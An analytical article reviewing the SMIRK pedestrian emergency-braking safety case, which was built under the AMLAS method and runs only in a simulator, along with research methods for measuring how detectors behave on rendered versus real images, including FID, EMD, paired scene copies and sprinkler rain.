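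Hawkins and colleagues also want verification data to test a network to the point of failure with difficult but realistic cases. SMIRK's verification data used the same 616 scenarios as its training data, and only the people and shapes were new.

### What the detector did on the verification images

Engineers from Infotiv, a firm that had no part in developing the network, ran the verification. The team had adapted most of the requirements from the pedestrian-crossing example by Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues. These are the main results:

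| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so the detector appears to find only 96.1% of pedestrians even though it misses few. Dividing by the number of pedestrians gives miss rates of 0.19% and 3.4% within 50 metres.

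The detector alone failed the requirement on false positives. Roughly half of its 330 false positives within 80 metres were pyramids, and the others were mostly images of the boy in which the predicted box overlapped too little with the true one. The safety cage's autoencoder rejected all the shapes, as intended, and left 23 false positives, well within the limit. It also raised the miss rate to about 18 times that of the detector alone.

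The autoencoder caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. Of these, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the boy and 13 of the woman in business clothes. The worker was probably missed so often because of his clothing, since the autoencoder had learned what is normal from three people in casual and office clothes.

Each figure went through the same scenarios, so about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres show the worker. SMIRK missed him in nearly 9% of them, above the 7% limit. The overall miss rate of 3.2% meets the limit only because SMIRK rarely missed the other two figures. SMIRK must also identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance, and this result does not seem to meet that requirement.

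The team did not draw this conclusion. It checked the requirements separately only for the boy, who had the most misses overall. Nearly all of those misses occurred when he was more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. Within 50 metres, the miss rate for him was 0.81%.

The earlier internal test had not revealed the problem. It used two figures, a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual, and the autoencoder caused only 21 additional misses in about 135,000 images of pedestrians. With different figures in the final test, the safety cage could have appeared to cause almost no additional misses, or many more than it did. More images of the same three figures would not have reduced this uncertainty.

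The last row of the table has a second problem. The specification requires that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses no pedestrian in more than one image. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the team compared its result with a limit of 3%. SMIRK failed in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit but not the specified 1%. Either one of the numbers is a mistake or the team changed the limit. The requirement matters because misses in consecutive images are more dangerous than isolated ones, which a system can make up for by using the images before and after.

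Apart from the autoencoder's rejections, the detector missed only 165 people within 50 metres. It also missed 165 of the 1,031 people whose bounding boxes touched the edge of the image, and these are probably the same cases. If so, it found everyone within 50 metres who was fully in view. That would be very surprising on a real street, and mainly reflects how easy it is to see a lone figure against a green field.

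### Braking tests

The team then tested the complete system with a moving car. It varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's figure, speed, direction and starting point, which gave 2,430 combinations. It chose 25 of these that together cover every pair of values, which is weaker than the three-way coverage used for SynPeDS. Another 13 scenarios put shapes in the car's path.

SMIRK started braking for the pedestrian in all 25 scenarios, always in the first image after the radar's alert. It never braked for a shape. The team repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in their numerical values and reports that SMIRK passed again.

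In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one, the person started 15 metres ahead, and SMIRK slowed the car from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before the impact. In the other, the person started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit them at almost full speed. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, and at such short distances a collision may be unavoidable. But the team does not explain why braking reduced the car's speed by 29 km/h in one case and hardly at all in the other.

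Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and SMIRK braked for him every time. This is little reassurance, because a system that fails to brake for one worker in ten would pass all four tests about two times out of three.

### Data requirements in a world made by the tool

Most of the work in AMLAS's data stage concerns the difference between the data and the place where the system will operate. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to consider this difference when checking the data's relevance. In a note, they add that if some of the data came from a simulator, developers should identify how it differs from reality and show that the differences do not matter for building a safe system.

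*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of what this involves even with real images. Developers are building a stop-sign detector for British roads from pictures taken in Germany with a different camera. They have to argue that the two cameras are comparable, and find and remove the German signs that do not exist in Britain.

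The SMIRK team had no comparable task. It checked relevance by reviewing the scripts that generated the images and a sample of the images themselves. A code review can confirm that the camera was at the right height and that the figure followed the intended path, but not that a neural network would respond to the figure as it would to a real person on a road. The team did not need to show this, because SMIRK will only ever process images of figures from the same catalogue.

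The team treated accuracy just as simply, taking the simulator's labels as correct and again looking at a sample. One of its examples shows that an exact label can still be a bad one. The detector drew a reasonable box around a person partly in view, but the true box was much larger, probably because it included a single stray pixel of the person lower down that a human annotator would hardly have noticed. The overlap between the boxes was 0.3, so the detection counted as an error.

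The empty road affected completeness most. The team required examples of pedestrians at different levels of occlusion, but the scenes contain no other objects that could block the view of a person. The only partly visible pedestrians are those cut off by the edge of the image as they enter or leave. The detector found 84% of these, or 78% with the autoencoder. The data can therefore be complete for this ODD without including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, one of the most dangerous situations in ordinary traffic.

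Hawkins and colleagues return to simulators in the last two stages, verification and deployment. Their verification argument includes a claim that the test platform is sufficiently representative of the platform on which the component will run, and they leave users of the method to develop that claim. The SMIRK team cites its verification log as evidence, but the log covers the independence of the testers, the choice of test data and the scoring, and doesn't address whether the platform is representative. In the deployment stage, developers who test in a simulator must show that it represents the actual operating environment. The written description of SMIRK's deployment argument contains no such claim. Neither omission is a mistake if Pro-SiVIC is the operating environment, because both claims are then true by definition.

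### The limits that the team reports

The SMIRK team acknowledges that a shortage of negative examples, meaning images of things that are not pedestrians, is a particular weakness of simulated data. A camera on a real road records dogs, signposts, shadows and rubbish bags without anyone planning it, but in Pro-SiVIC objects appear only if a script puts them there, and hardly anything in the background changes except the clouds. The team had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell people from shapes. It says that how to specify negative examples for a simulator is an open question.

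The simulated radar is another weak point. The team gave all eight human figures the simulator's radar signature for a human body, and all five shapes the same simple spherical signature. A boy therefore has the same signature as a man. Because SMIRK uses the camera only when the radar triggers it, the team accepts that more detailed signatures might have changed the results of the braking tests.

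The autoencoder checks only the contents of the bounding box, a limitation that would matter more outside the simulator. The team first fed it the whole camera image, and it showed promise in detecting nightfall or heavy fog, conditions in which SMIRK should not operate. But it could not pick out the shapes, which were too small a part of the image. The team solved that problem by switching to the contents of the bounding box, but lost the broader check. This does no harm in the simulator, where it gets dark only if someone programs nightfall.

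The SMIRK team writes that it has not systematically analysed how the safety case would generalise to a real vehicle. It expects the requirements to carry over, and the data and deployment stages to change most. It also recommends comparing SMIRK with physical tests and running it in other simulators, because it had earlier found that similar scenarios can give quite different results in different simulators.

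RISE, which hosts the code, says more bluntly, "Under no circumstances shall SMIRK be used in real vehicles". The wording partly reflects legal caution, since the industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. RISE also notes that the safety case covers only the problems specific to machine learning. The safety case assumes that the surrounding development meets ISO 26262, the standard for failures of a car's electronics and software.

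### A narrow claim or a missing argument

The SMIRK safety case is defensible as a demonstration of method. Before it, engineers had guidance on what a safety case for a neural network should contain, but no complete public example to study or criticise. If the project had also tried to solve the simulation-to-reality problem, it probably would not have finished. The team states openly that its claims apply only to the simulator. Its published tables are detailed enough for an outsider to find the problem with the construction worker, and few manufacturers publish anything that would allow this.

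Restricting the ODD is also a normal way to make a system safer. A manufacturer that cannot show that its system works at night may limit it to daylight. Seen this way, the SMIRK team took the same precaution further by restricting the ODD to a simulator.

But an ODD limit protects people only if someone can enforce it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that measures the light and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. No car can ensure that the person stepping into the road is one of eight figures from a catalogue. The autoencoder comes closest to enforcing that limit, by preventing emergency braking for people who look unfamiliar. This is tolerable in a simulator, but on a road it would mean not braking for a construction worker because of his clothes.

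The written ODD doesn't mention the catalogue, either. A real girl crossing a quiet country road on a sunny day would meet every condition in it, but none of the evidence concerns real people. The argument also uses real-world reasons throughout. The team rates the hazards by how likely they are to kill someone, compares its figures with Swedish accident victims and worries about fairness to women and children, none of which matters if the only possible victims are computer models. A reader could easily conclude that the case is about real country roads with a few simplifications.

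The critics are therefore right about what is missing, though the team never claimed to have supplied it. SMIRK shows that a team can carry out all six stages of AMLAS for a network trained and tested on synthetic images. It does not show that synthetic images can meet AMLAS's relevance requirement for a real car, because the team never had to try. SMIRK mainly gives real projects a possible failure to test for. A safety cage trained on a few kinds of clothing may reject people who wear something else. Testing that would require photographs of real people in work clothes, and a detector and autoencoder trained on real images.

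Others can also omit this restriction when they cite the work. Paterson and colleagues welcome SMIRK as an independent application of AMLAS that provides impartial evidence about the method's benefits and limitations. They describe it as a pedestrian emergency-braking system and mention simulation only as a form of further evaluation. A reader relying only on their summary would not learn that SMIRK has operated only in a simulator.

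## How the difference between rendered and real images is measured

Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about real streets from rendered ones has to measure the simulation-to-reality gap. The SMIRK team did not have to, because its system runs only in simulation. Researchers have measured the gap by swapping training and test data, by computing a distance between two collections of images, by running a detector on copies of recorded scenes, and by generating new images from the labels of real ones. Much of this work concerns training on renderings, whereas a tester usually has a network trained on photographs and needs to know what its results on renderings mean.

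### Swapping training and test data

The usual measurement needs one real and one synthetic dataset, both with labels. Researchers train a network on each, test both networks on both datasets, and enter the four scores in a table. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, did this for classifiers that name the traffic sign in a close-up picture. The photographs came from a standard German benchmark, GTSRB, and the renderings from the team's own dataset. These are the shares of signs that the classifiers named correctly, for the 43 kinds of sign that both datasets contain:

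| | Tested on photographs | Tested on renderings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Trained on renderings | 98.3% | 99.5% |

For training, the renderings are nearly as good as photographs. A classifier trained only on rendered signs correctly classifies 1.6 percentage points fewer real signs than one trained on photographs.

The renderings work much less well for testing. The classifier trained on photographs makes errors on 0.1% of photographs and 10.6% of renderings, a gap of −10.5 points, so a tester who relied on the rendered result would overestimate its error rate on photographs about a hundredfold. The gap is reversed for the classifier trained on renderings, which makes errors on 0.5% of renderings and 1.7% of photographs, so the rendered test gives false confidence. The same renderings can therefore overstate or understate a classifier's error rate on photographs,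 depending on its training data.

Sielemann and colleagues write that the requirements for test data are "considerably higher" than for training data, because testers must be able to estimate from an effect on rendered images how large it would be on real images that nobody has collected yet.

The team also ran a test of this kind, giving a classifier trained on photographs three sets of renderings with no, moderate and strong motion blur. The classifier's robustness score fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and then 0.84. This supports the claim that more blur makes signs harder to recognise, as long as the gap between renderings and photographs is about the same at each level of blur, which the team did not check with blurred photographs.

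### Why these scores mix appearance with content

The 10.5-point difference could have two causes. The renderings include night scenes, overexposed pictures and signs in shadow, so they may be harder to classify than the photographs. Sielemann and colleagues interpret the low score this way and conclude that their dataset is a demanding test. But the classifier may also have scored lower because something in the renderings is unnatural, and the four scores cannot separate the two causes.

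One comparison in the study isolates the effect of the rendering method, which is part of the difference in appearance. The team rendered every picture twice, once with Cycles, the physically based renderer that KI Absicherung also used, and once with OGRE, a faster and simpler engine. Both versions show the same signs in the same conditions. The classifier trained on photographs scored 89.4% on the Cycles version and 87.4% on the OGRE version, so the rendering method accounts for the 2-point difference. The choice of renderer made almost no difference for training, as classifiers trained on the two versions scored 98.3% and 98.2% on photographs. These results partly answer the question KI Absicherung left open about how realistic an image has to be, although a flat metal sign is much easier to render convincingly than a person.

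The rest of the gap is unexplained. It may come from the harder conditions or from something both versions share, such as the dirt that a generative model added to the signs.

In street scenes the confusion is worse, because two datasets can also differ in how many people they show, how far away those people are and which pixels are labelled as a person. Duc, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the domain gap*, raise the same objection about lidar. They argue that the usual comparison uses an invented city and datasets that define their classes differently, and that its single score combines the effects of sensor noise, flaws in the virtual world and weaknesses of the network. They cite an experiment in which a network's segmentation score fell from 76.5% on scans from a stationary laser scanner to 32.0% on scans from a scanner on a vehicle. Both sets of scans were real, but if the vehicle's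 scans had been simulated, most people would have attributed the drop to the simulator.

Real datasets therefore make a good control. A drop in performance from photographs to renderings is evidence about rendering only to the extent that it exceeds the drop from one set of photographs to another. The KI Absicherung renderings would have passed this check too easily, because a network trained on Cityscapes did better on them than on two other sets of real photographs.

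### Distances between collections of images

Researchers can also compare two collections of images without running a detector. The most widely used measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which needs no labels. It starts with Inception, a network trained to classify everyday photographs. Each image goes through this network, and the researcher keeps the list of numbers that the network computes internally, known as features, and not its final answer. For each collection, the researcher then calculates the average of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The distance is:

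FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term compares the averages and the second compares the variation. With only one feature, the FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose the feature has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on photographs, and an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 on renderings. The FID is then (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

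An FID of zero means that the two collections have the same feature averages and covariances, but the images may still differ in other ways. FID has no upper limit or natural unit, so a score of 60 means little except in comparison with another FID. The features describe the whole image, and a distant pedestrian fills very little of it. Removing every crouching child from a dataset would probably leave the FID almost unchanged.

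Researchers also can't tell from the number what differs between the images, so they have to look for that separately. Hofmeijer and colleagues report one such difference: synthetic images tend to vary less than photographs in their finest detail, probably because their textures are simpler. Adding random variation to the fine detail of the training images helped detectors perform better on real ones.

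Hagn was dissatisfied with FID because it did not predict how well a network trained on one dataset would do on another. Hagn's alternative uses the results of the networks themselves:

1. Train one network on photographs from the target dataset and another of the same design on the synthetic images.
2. Run both on the same real validation images.
3. Score each image separately by IoU, averaged over 11 classes such as road, car and person.
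4. Sort each network's scores from lowest to highest.
5. Subtract the two lists position by position and average the absolute differences.

The result is an earth mover's distance (EMD), the average number of points one network's scores would have to shift to match the other's. If the network trained on photographs scores 60%, 80% and 90% on three images and the other scores 30%, 50% and 85%, the differences are 30, 30 and 5 points, and the EMD is their average, about 21.7.

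Hagn prefers the EMD to comparing two averages because a network that is mediocre on every image can have the same average as one that is excellent on half of them and poor on the rest. The EMD loses this advantage when one network scores lower at every position in the sorted lists, because it then equals the difference between the averages. In the example, the averages are 76.7% and 55%, so both methods give 21.7. Sorting also discards which image got which score, so the EMD could be zero even if one network failed only at night and the other only in low sun.

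To justify the measure, Hagn trained six networks on Cityscapes from different random starting points and found nearly identical distributions of scores. Hagn takes this as proof that the training data alone determine the distribution. The result is good evidence that the random starting point hardly matters, but all six networks had the same design and training settings, so the experiment could not show whether those affect the distribution.

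Unlike FID, the EMD depends on direction. A network trained on Mapillary Vistas, a varied collection of street photographs, did almost as well on another collection, BDD100K, as a network trained on BDD100K itself. The EMD in this direction was 1.42. When the network was trained on BDD100K and tested on Mapillary Vistas, the EMD was 10.36. The FID between the two collections is 29.66 in both directions.

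### Tuning a simulated camera

Hagn and Grau used the EMD to make renderings from KI Absicherung more like photographs. Many renderers assume an ideal camera, but a real lens blurs the image slightly and leaves coloured fringes along edges, and a real sensor adds noise and cannot record very bright and very dark areas at once. The researchers wrote a program to add these effects to finished renderings and took its initial settings from Cityscapes photographs, for example by measuring the fringes on traffic signs near the edge of the image. An optimisation program then repeatedly changed the settings, briefly trained a network on the altered renderings and calculated the EMD on Cityscapes.

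| Network trained on | Mean IoU on Cityscapes | IoU for people | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings without camera effects | 40.4% | 51.3% | 32.7 |
| Renderings with measured camera effects | 44.7% | 59.2% | 29.8 |
| Renderings with tuned camera effects | 47.6% | 59.7% | 26.5 |
| Cityscapes photographs | 81.6% | 82.6% | – |

Adding the flaws of a real camera to the rendered images clearly helped, especially in recognizing people. But it closed less than a fifth of the performance gap with a network trained on photographs, so most of the gap must have other causes, such as differences in the scenes themselves.

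It is less certain how much the tuning contributed. The share of saturated pixels rose from 2.0% to 2.11%, and the noise and brightness settings stayed the same to at least five decimal places. The coloured-fringe setting is given as 0.08 before tuning and 0.008 afterwards, which is either a misprint or a tenfold reduction. Hagn describes all the changes as slight. If they were, they are unlikely to have caused a three-point gain in mean IoU, and chance differences between training runs may explain part of it.

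The camera effects also reduced the EMD on four sets of photographs other than Cityscapes, for example from 34.95 to 29.32 on A2D2, Audi's collection of driving images. According to FID, however, the same effects made the renderings less similar to three of those four sets, including A2D2, where the distance rose from 116.5 to 121.6. Someone using FID to judge the simulated camera on A2D2 would have rejected a change that helped.

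### Similar images and different behaviour

Hagn calculated both distances for a range of datasets. These are the distances from Cityscapes, with the EMD calculated for a network trained on the dataset in question and tested on Cityscapes photographs:

| Dataset | Type | FID | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synscapes | Rendered | 43.9 | 20.6 |
| Mapillary Vistas | Photographs | 59.7 | 4.1 |
| BDD100K | Photographs | 59.9 | 12.1 |
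| India Driving Dataset | Photographs | 68.9 | 13.0 |
| GTAV | Video game | 85.8 | 36.4 |
| A2D2 | Photographs | 98.5 | 10.9 |
| KI Absicherung, tuned camera | Rendered | 112.4 | 26.5 |

By FID, the rendered dataset Synscapes is the most similar to Cityscapes, but networks trained on any of the four sets of photographs did better on Cityscapes than the network trained on Synscapes. Compared with Synscapes, A2D2 has more than twice the FID from Cityscapes but only about half the EMD.

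The Inception network learned to tell everyday objects apart, and its features summarise the overall look of a picture. A detector that has to find the edge of a trouser leg against a parked car relies on other details, which the renderer may get wrong even when the light, colours and composition look right. The FID between two collections of images is therefore weak evidence of whether a detector will behave the same way on both.

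The EMD is closer to what a network does, but it still concerns training. It compares two networks on the same photographs, whereas a tester needs to compare one network's results on photographs with its results on renderings. Hagn also tested the Cityscapes network on Synscapes, which gave an EMD of 23.6, but the reference was a network trained on Synscapes. The figure therefore measures how much better that network does on Synscapes, not how far the Cityscapes network's score on Synscapes is from its score on real streets.

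### Measuring the content separately

Some of Hagn's other measurements are based only on what the scenes contain, not on their appearance. For one of them, Hagn divided the image into a grid of 100 by 100 cells, counted how often each cell showed part of a person, and compared the resulting map with the one for Cityscapes. In the VALERIE dataset, the sequences with the placement of people closest to that in Cityscapes also produced the best networks. SynPeDS did not follow this pattern as closely, since its fifth delivery matched the real placement less well than its fourth but produced a better network. Hagn attributes the better result to the larger number of human figures.

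Another measurement counts the real pedestrians who have no rendered counterpart. Hagn described each pedestrian by the properties from the earlier detection study, such as distance, size, occlusion and contrast, and compressed these into two numbers so that each pedestrian could be plotted as a point. A program then drew an outline around the rendered pedestrians, and Hagn counted the real ones from CityPersons that fell outside it. There were 70 with one VALERIE sequence and 35 after the later sequences were added.

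The count depends a lot on how tightly the program draws the outline. At the tightest setting, 576 real pedestrians fell outside the outline of the first sequence, and at the loosest only six did. Hagn chose a range of settings that looked reasonable on the plot. The count is still more useful to a tester than an average distance, because each point outside the outline is a real person in a particular photograph, whom someone can look at and, if necessary, add to the scenes. It will not reveal missing poses or clothes unless they affect the size of the box or the contrast.

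### Comparing scores on copied scenes

Paired scenes avoid much of this difficulty because the real and rendered versions have the same layout. Running one detector on both directly measures how its performance on rendered images differs from its performance on real ones, which is the difference that matters for testing.

On Virtual KITTI, the average gap is −1.4 percentage points, but the gaps on individual drives are much larger. Ignoring the signs, the real and synthetic miss rates differ by 4.3 points on average, more than a third of the average real miss rate. The copies match the real ranking of the drives more closely. In nine of the ten possible pairs of drives, the drive with the higher miss rate on the copy also has the higher miss rate in reality; the exception is the busy junction and the forest road. On this evidence, copied scenes support a comparison claim about which drive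 is harder much better than a rate claim. But the evidence covers only five drives and concerns cars, not pedestrians, and Gaidon and colleagues had tuned the tracker to make the two versions agree.

dSPACE, a German company that makes simulation tools, repeated the comparison for KI Data Tooling, the sister project of KI Absicherung. In *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Hemion, Hengsbach and colleagues, 2024), the company's final report, the measure is mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections across all confidence thresholds. The mAP was higher on the synthetic version in four of the six scenes that dSPACE compared. In the experiment by Gaidon and colleagues, the copy was easier in only two of five. The two teams used different measures, so the results do not contradict each other, but they do suggest that a gap belongs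 to a particular detector and way of scoring as much as to the images.

Those mAP values came from the original labels. Hemion and colleagues later drew the boxes from both datasets over the same image and found enough disagreement that they cleaned up the labels and recalculated the scores. Gaidon and colleagues had also attributed part of their gap to labelling.

A rendered copy of a real scene is never exact. Hemion and colleagues point out that modelled trees and bushes will not match the real ones, however much effort goes into them, and that moving objects will not be in precisely the same place in both images. Subtracting one image from the other pixel by pixel would therefore mostly measure differences in foliage. Comparing detector scores is less sensitive to these mismatches, though a misplaced bush can still change the score if it hides a person.

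### Generating images from real labels

Building a copy by hand takes time, but a generative model can produce something similar automatically. In *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021) started from the labels of real Cityscapes images, which record the class of every pixel. A model called vid2vid, trained on Cityscapes, generated a new image from each set of labels. Each generated image had the same layout and correct labels as the original photograph and differed only in appearance. The researchers then ran a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes photographs on both the originals and the generated images.

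The comparison used two sets of image pairs. One had 500 images labelled by people, and the other had 15,000 video frames labelled by another network. The generated images in the larger set looked better because vid2vid works best on continuous video, but the labels were less trustworthy because they came from a network of the same family as the one under test.

For each image, the researchers compared the score on the photograph with the score on the generated picture. The correlation between the two scores was about 0.7 for people and for cars, but for the mean IoU over all classes it was only 0.40 in the smaller set and 0.46 in the larger one.

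The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. At 0.7 this is about half, so a network that does badly on the people in a generated picture will often do badly on the people in the photograph too, though there will be many exceptions. For the mean IoU the share is between 16% and 21%, so the score on a generated picture predicts little of the variation in the score on the photograph. Rosenzweig and colleagues call the results for people and cars "surprisingly strong", and these results are encouraging for finding failures. But even a perfect correlation would not support a rate claim, because if a network scored exactly half as well on every generated picture as on the matching photograph, the correlation would be 1 and the score would still be wrong by a factor of two.

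The researchers also checked whether the network made the same kind of mistake on both versions. For every region that the network had marked as one object or surface, they recorded 35 properties, such as its size and how uncertain the network was along its edge. They then used a simple program to predict from these properties whether the region came from a photograph or a generated picture. The program was usually right, and on average it was more accurate when given only the regions that the network had got completely wrong. Its accuracy did not depend on how far apart the IoU scores were, so the network can behave differently on the two versions even when its scores are similar. How much this matters is debatable. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that practical testing may not require closing the gap completely. A little extra uncertainty along the edge of a pavement, for example, would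 rarely change what a car does.

Their larger aim was to get around the appearance gap. Once the paired test shows acceptable agreement, a tester can build a dangerous scene in a simulator and keep only the scene's labels. The same generative model then turns these labels into images in the style of Cityscapes, so the new images should have the same appearance gap as the ones already tested. They tried this with 100 scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The network's mean IoU was 0.20, about 0.07 lower than on the images generated from Cityscapes labels, and its errors were distributed differently.

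This approach changes only the appearance of the scenes. The streets keep CARLA's layouts, so the lower score could mean that the scenes are harder or that the layouts are unnatural, the same ambiguity as with the traffic signs. Rare scenes are also a problem. Ordinary street images include few people lying in the road, so a generative model trained on them may draw such a person badly, and a detector could then miss the person because of the flawed image. Generative models also add things that are not in the labels. Hagn mentions models that learned the style of Cityscapes and added the recording car's Mercedes star to synthetic scenes.

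### Mixed training data and other sensors

Several recent measurements concern only training. In *How Real is CARLA's Dynamic Vision Sensor?*, Tan, Kumar B N and Chakravarthi (2025) studied event cameras, which record changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete images. CARLA imitates such a camera by comparing successive rendered frames. The researchers trained a detector to find vehicles and pedestrians at junctions from a fixed roadside position, and replaced more and more of the simulated recordings with real ones while keeping the total length the same. The detector's mAP on the main test set rose from 4.26 out of 100 with no real recordings to 15.69 with 86% real recordings.

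The trend is clear, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Tan and colleagues describe the test recordings in one place as entirely real and in another as about half simulated. They also trained no detector on real recordings alone, so there is no real-only baseline. On the validation set, where half the recordings were simulated, the score peaked at 33.16 with 71% real training data, but the detector with the most real training data had the lowest score, 12.21. Such a sharp fall may mean that something went wrong in that training run.

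Duc and colleagues got a more favourable result for lidar, with a comparison designed to avoid the faults they had criticised. They built a model of real streets, with separate windows and doors on the buildings, simulated a laser scan of it in CARLA, and labelled the real and simulated scans with the same 12 classes. Their new metric, DoGSS-PCL, compares the geometry and labels of the points in the two scans without using a neural network. They also trained segmentation networks on different mixtures of real and simulated data, and performance held up when half the training data were simulated. That result concerns training, while for testing, the metric can measure how accurate a simulated scan is but not whether a detector would perform the same on both scans.

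In their review of object detection, Hofmeijer and colleagues similarly found that even a small number of real images often considerably improves a detector trained on synthetic ones. They suggest that the real images stop the detector from relying on quirks of the renderer. One study they cite found that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features into whole objects. If so, a few real images may be enough to correct how the detector combines features, without retraining it to recognize edges and textures.

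Training a detector to work on real images may not require labels for those images. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) trained a pedestrian detector on labelled synthetic images and unlabelled photographs, and reports that it adapted successfully to the real world. Testing still requires labelled real images, because calculating the miss rate depends on knowing where the people are.

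### Rain as a reference

Measuring the gap for weather requires real images of that weather. Heavy rain cannot be scheduled, so test sites make their own with sprinklers. A real sensor records real water, so the data is not synthetic, but the rain is still an imitation, and *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be a poor one. The paper cites measurements at CARISSMA, a German test site, where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. At the French site PAVIN, a setting of 175 produced about 139.

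The size of the drops and where they fall can affect lidar results, as well as the amount of water. In one reported lidar experiment, the number of laser points returned from a target fell as the rain became heavier, then partly recovered at the highest setting, 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered both drop size and where the drops fell. A tester who knew only the rain settings might have concluded that lidar works better in extreme rain than in ordinary heavy rain.

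Xia and colleagues propose describing the rain along the path between sensor and target. They measured drop sizes and speeds at 45 points in a sprayed area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and compared them with about 10,000 samples of natural rain. They also checked lidar results against 728 recordings made in real rain. The two paths they judged most suitable corresponded to 11.5 and 8.3 millimetres of natural rain per hour, a difference of almost 40% within the same sprayed area.

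Testers can use this work to determine which real conditions a result applies to. It also matters for validating rendered rain, because if a team compares its renderings with sprinkler recordings and relies on the nominal setting, part of the gap it measures will come from the sprinklers.

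## How to check whether a detector treats a rendered scene like the real one

Suppose a detector misses 10 of the 100 pedestrians in a set of photographs, and also 10 of the 100 in rendered copies of the same scenes. Both miss rates are 10%, so the simulation-to-reality gap in miss rate is zero. But the detector may have missed only two people in both sets. The other eight it missed in each set would then be people it found in the other. A tester who saw only the renderings would overlook eight real failures and investigate eight that do not occur in the photographs.

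For N pedestrians, let b be the number that the detector misses only in the photographs, and c the number it misses only in the renderings. Then:

gap = (b − c) ÷ N

disagreement = (b + c) ÷ N

In the example, the gap is 0 and the disagreement is 16%. Calculating the disagreement requires running the same detector, with the same weights and settings, on the real and rendered versions of each scene.

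If simulated and real images are not paired, a detector can have similar average scores on both sets without treating each scene the same way. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) darkened well-lit photographs of people computationally, including the noise that a real sensor produces in the dark. They compared a detector's results on these images with its results on real low-light images of other people. Its average precision was similar on both sets, so they conclude that it can hardly distinguish them. But the sets show different people in different scenes, matched only for size and brightness, so the experiment cannot show whether the detector would miss the same person in both.

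The evidence supports the claim that calculated darkness is, on average, about as hard for the detector as real darkness. This is useful because the real test images included very few people in deep darkness, so performance looked constant at every light level. The darkened images showed that the detector finds nobody once the light falls below about 3.5 electrons per pixel, unless the camera amplifies the signal.

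### Comparing outputs

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define several kinds of fidelity for a single synthetic image. Let f be the detector, xₛ the synthetic image, xᵣ a real image of the same scene, D a measure of distance and ε a tolerance. The outputs agree if

D(f(xₛ), f(xᵣ)) ≤ ε

A rendered image xₛ has input fidelity to the real image xᵣ if the distance between them, D(xₛ, xᵣ), is at most ε. This is roughly what people mean by photorealism. Cheng and colleagues prove that input fidelity guarantees output agreement only if the detector is robust, meaning that no image change of size ε or less can move its output beyond the allowed tolerance. Neural networks often lack this robustness, so a detector can give different results for a real scene and a rendering that looks almost perfect.

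For a detector, D has to compare two lists of boxes. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, did this with neural reconstructions of recorded drives. They scored the detections on the renderings as if the detections on the photographs were the ground truth, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores. The result, which they call detection agreement, is high if the detector makes the same mistakes on both versions. The score combines finding the same objects with placing them accurately, so it is not simply a percentage of objects. These are the results for three detectors trained on photographs:

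| Detector | mAP on photographs | mAP on renderings | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 |

PETR and BEVFormer have nearly the same mAP on photographs, but BEVFormer scores almost nine points higher on the renderings. A tester with only the renderings would have wrongly concluded that BEVFormer is the better detector, at least by mAP. The low agreement score is a warning that the renderings reduce PETR's performance much more than BEVFormer's.

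Lindström and colleagues also tried changing the detectors instead of the renderings. When they included some rendered images in further training, PETR's agreement rose to 70.7, but its mAP on photographs fell to 35.1. BEVFormer's agreement rose less, and its mAP on photographs did not fall. This is a legitimate way to make simulation more informative, provided that the car uses the retrained detector.

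The figures cover all kinds of objects, and agreement on pedestrians may well be lower. The reconstruction method treats every moving object as rigid, which suits a car much better than a pedestrian. Lindström and colleagues also left out night scenes and heavy rain because the method could not handle them.

For BEVFormer, agreement was higher in sequences with better scores on FID or on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. This result is more favourable to FID than Hagn's comparisons of whole datasets, but the two are compatible because all the renderings here came from one method. FID may be useful for finding the drives that a particular renderer reproduced badly, and still be a poor way to choose between a video game and a set of photographs from another city.

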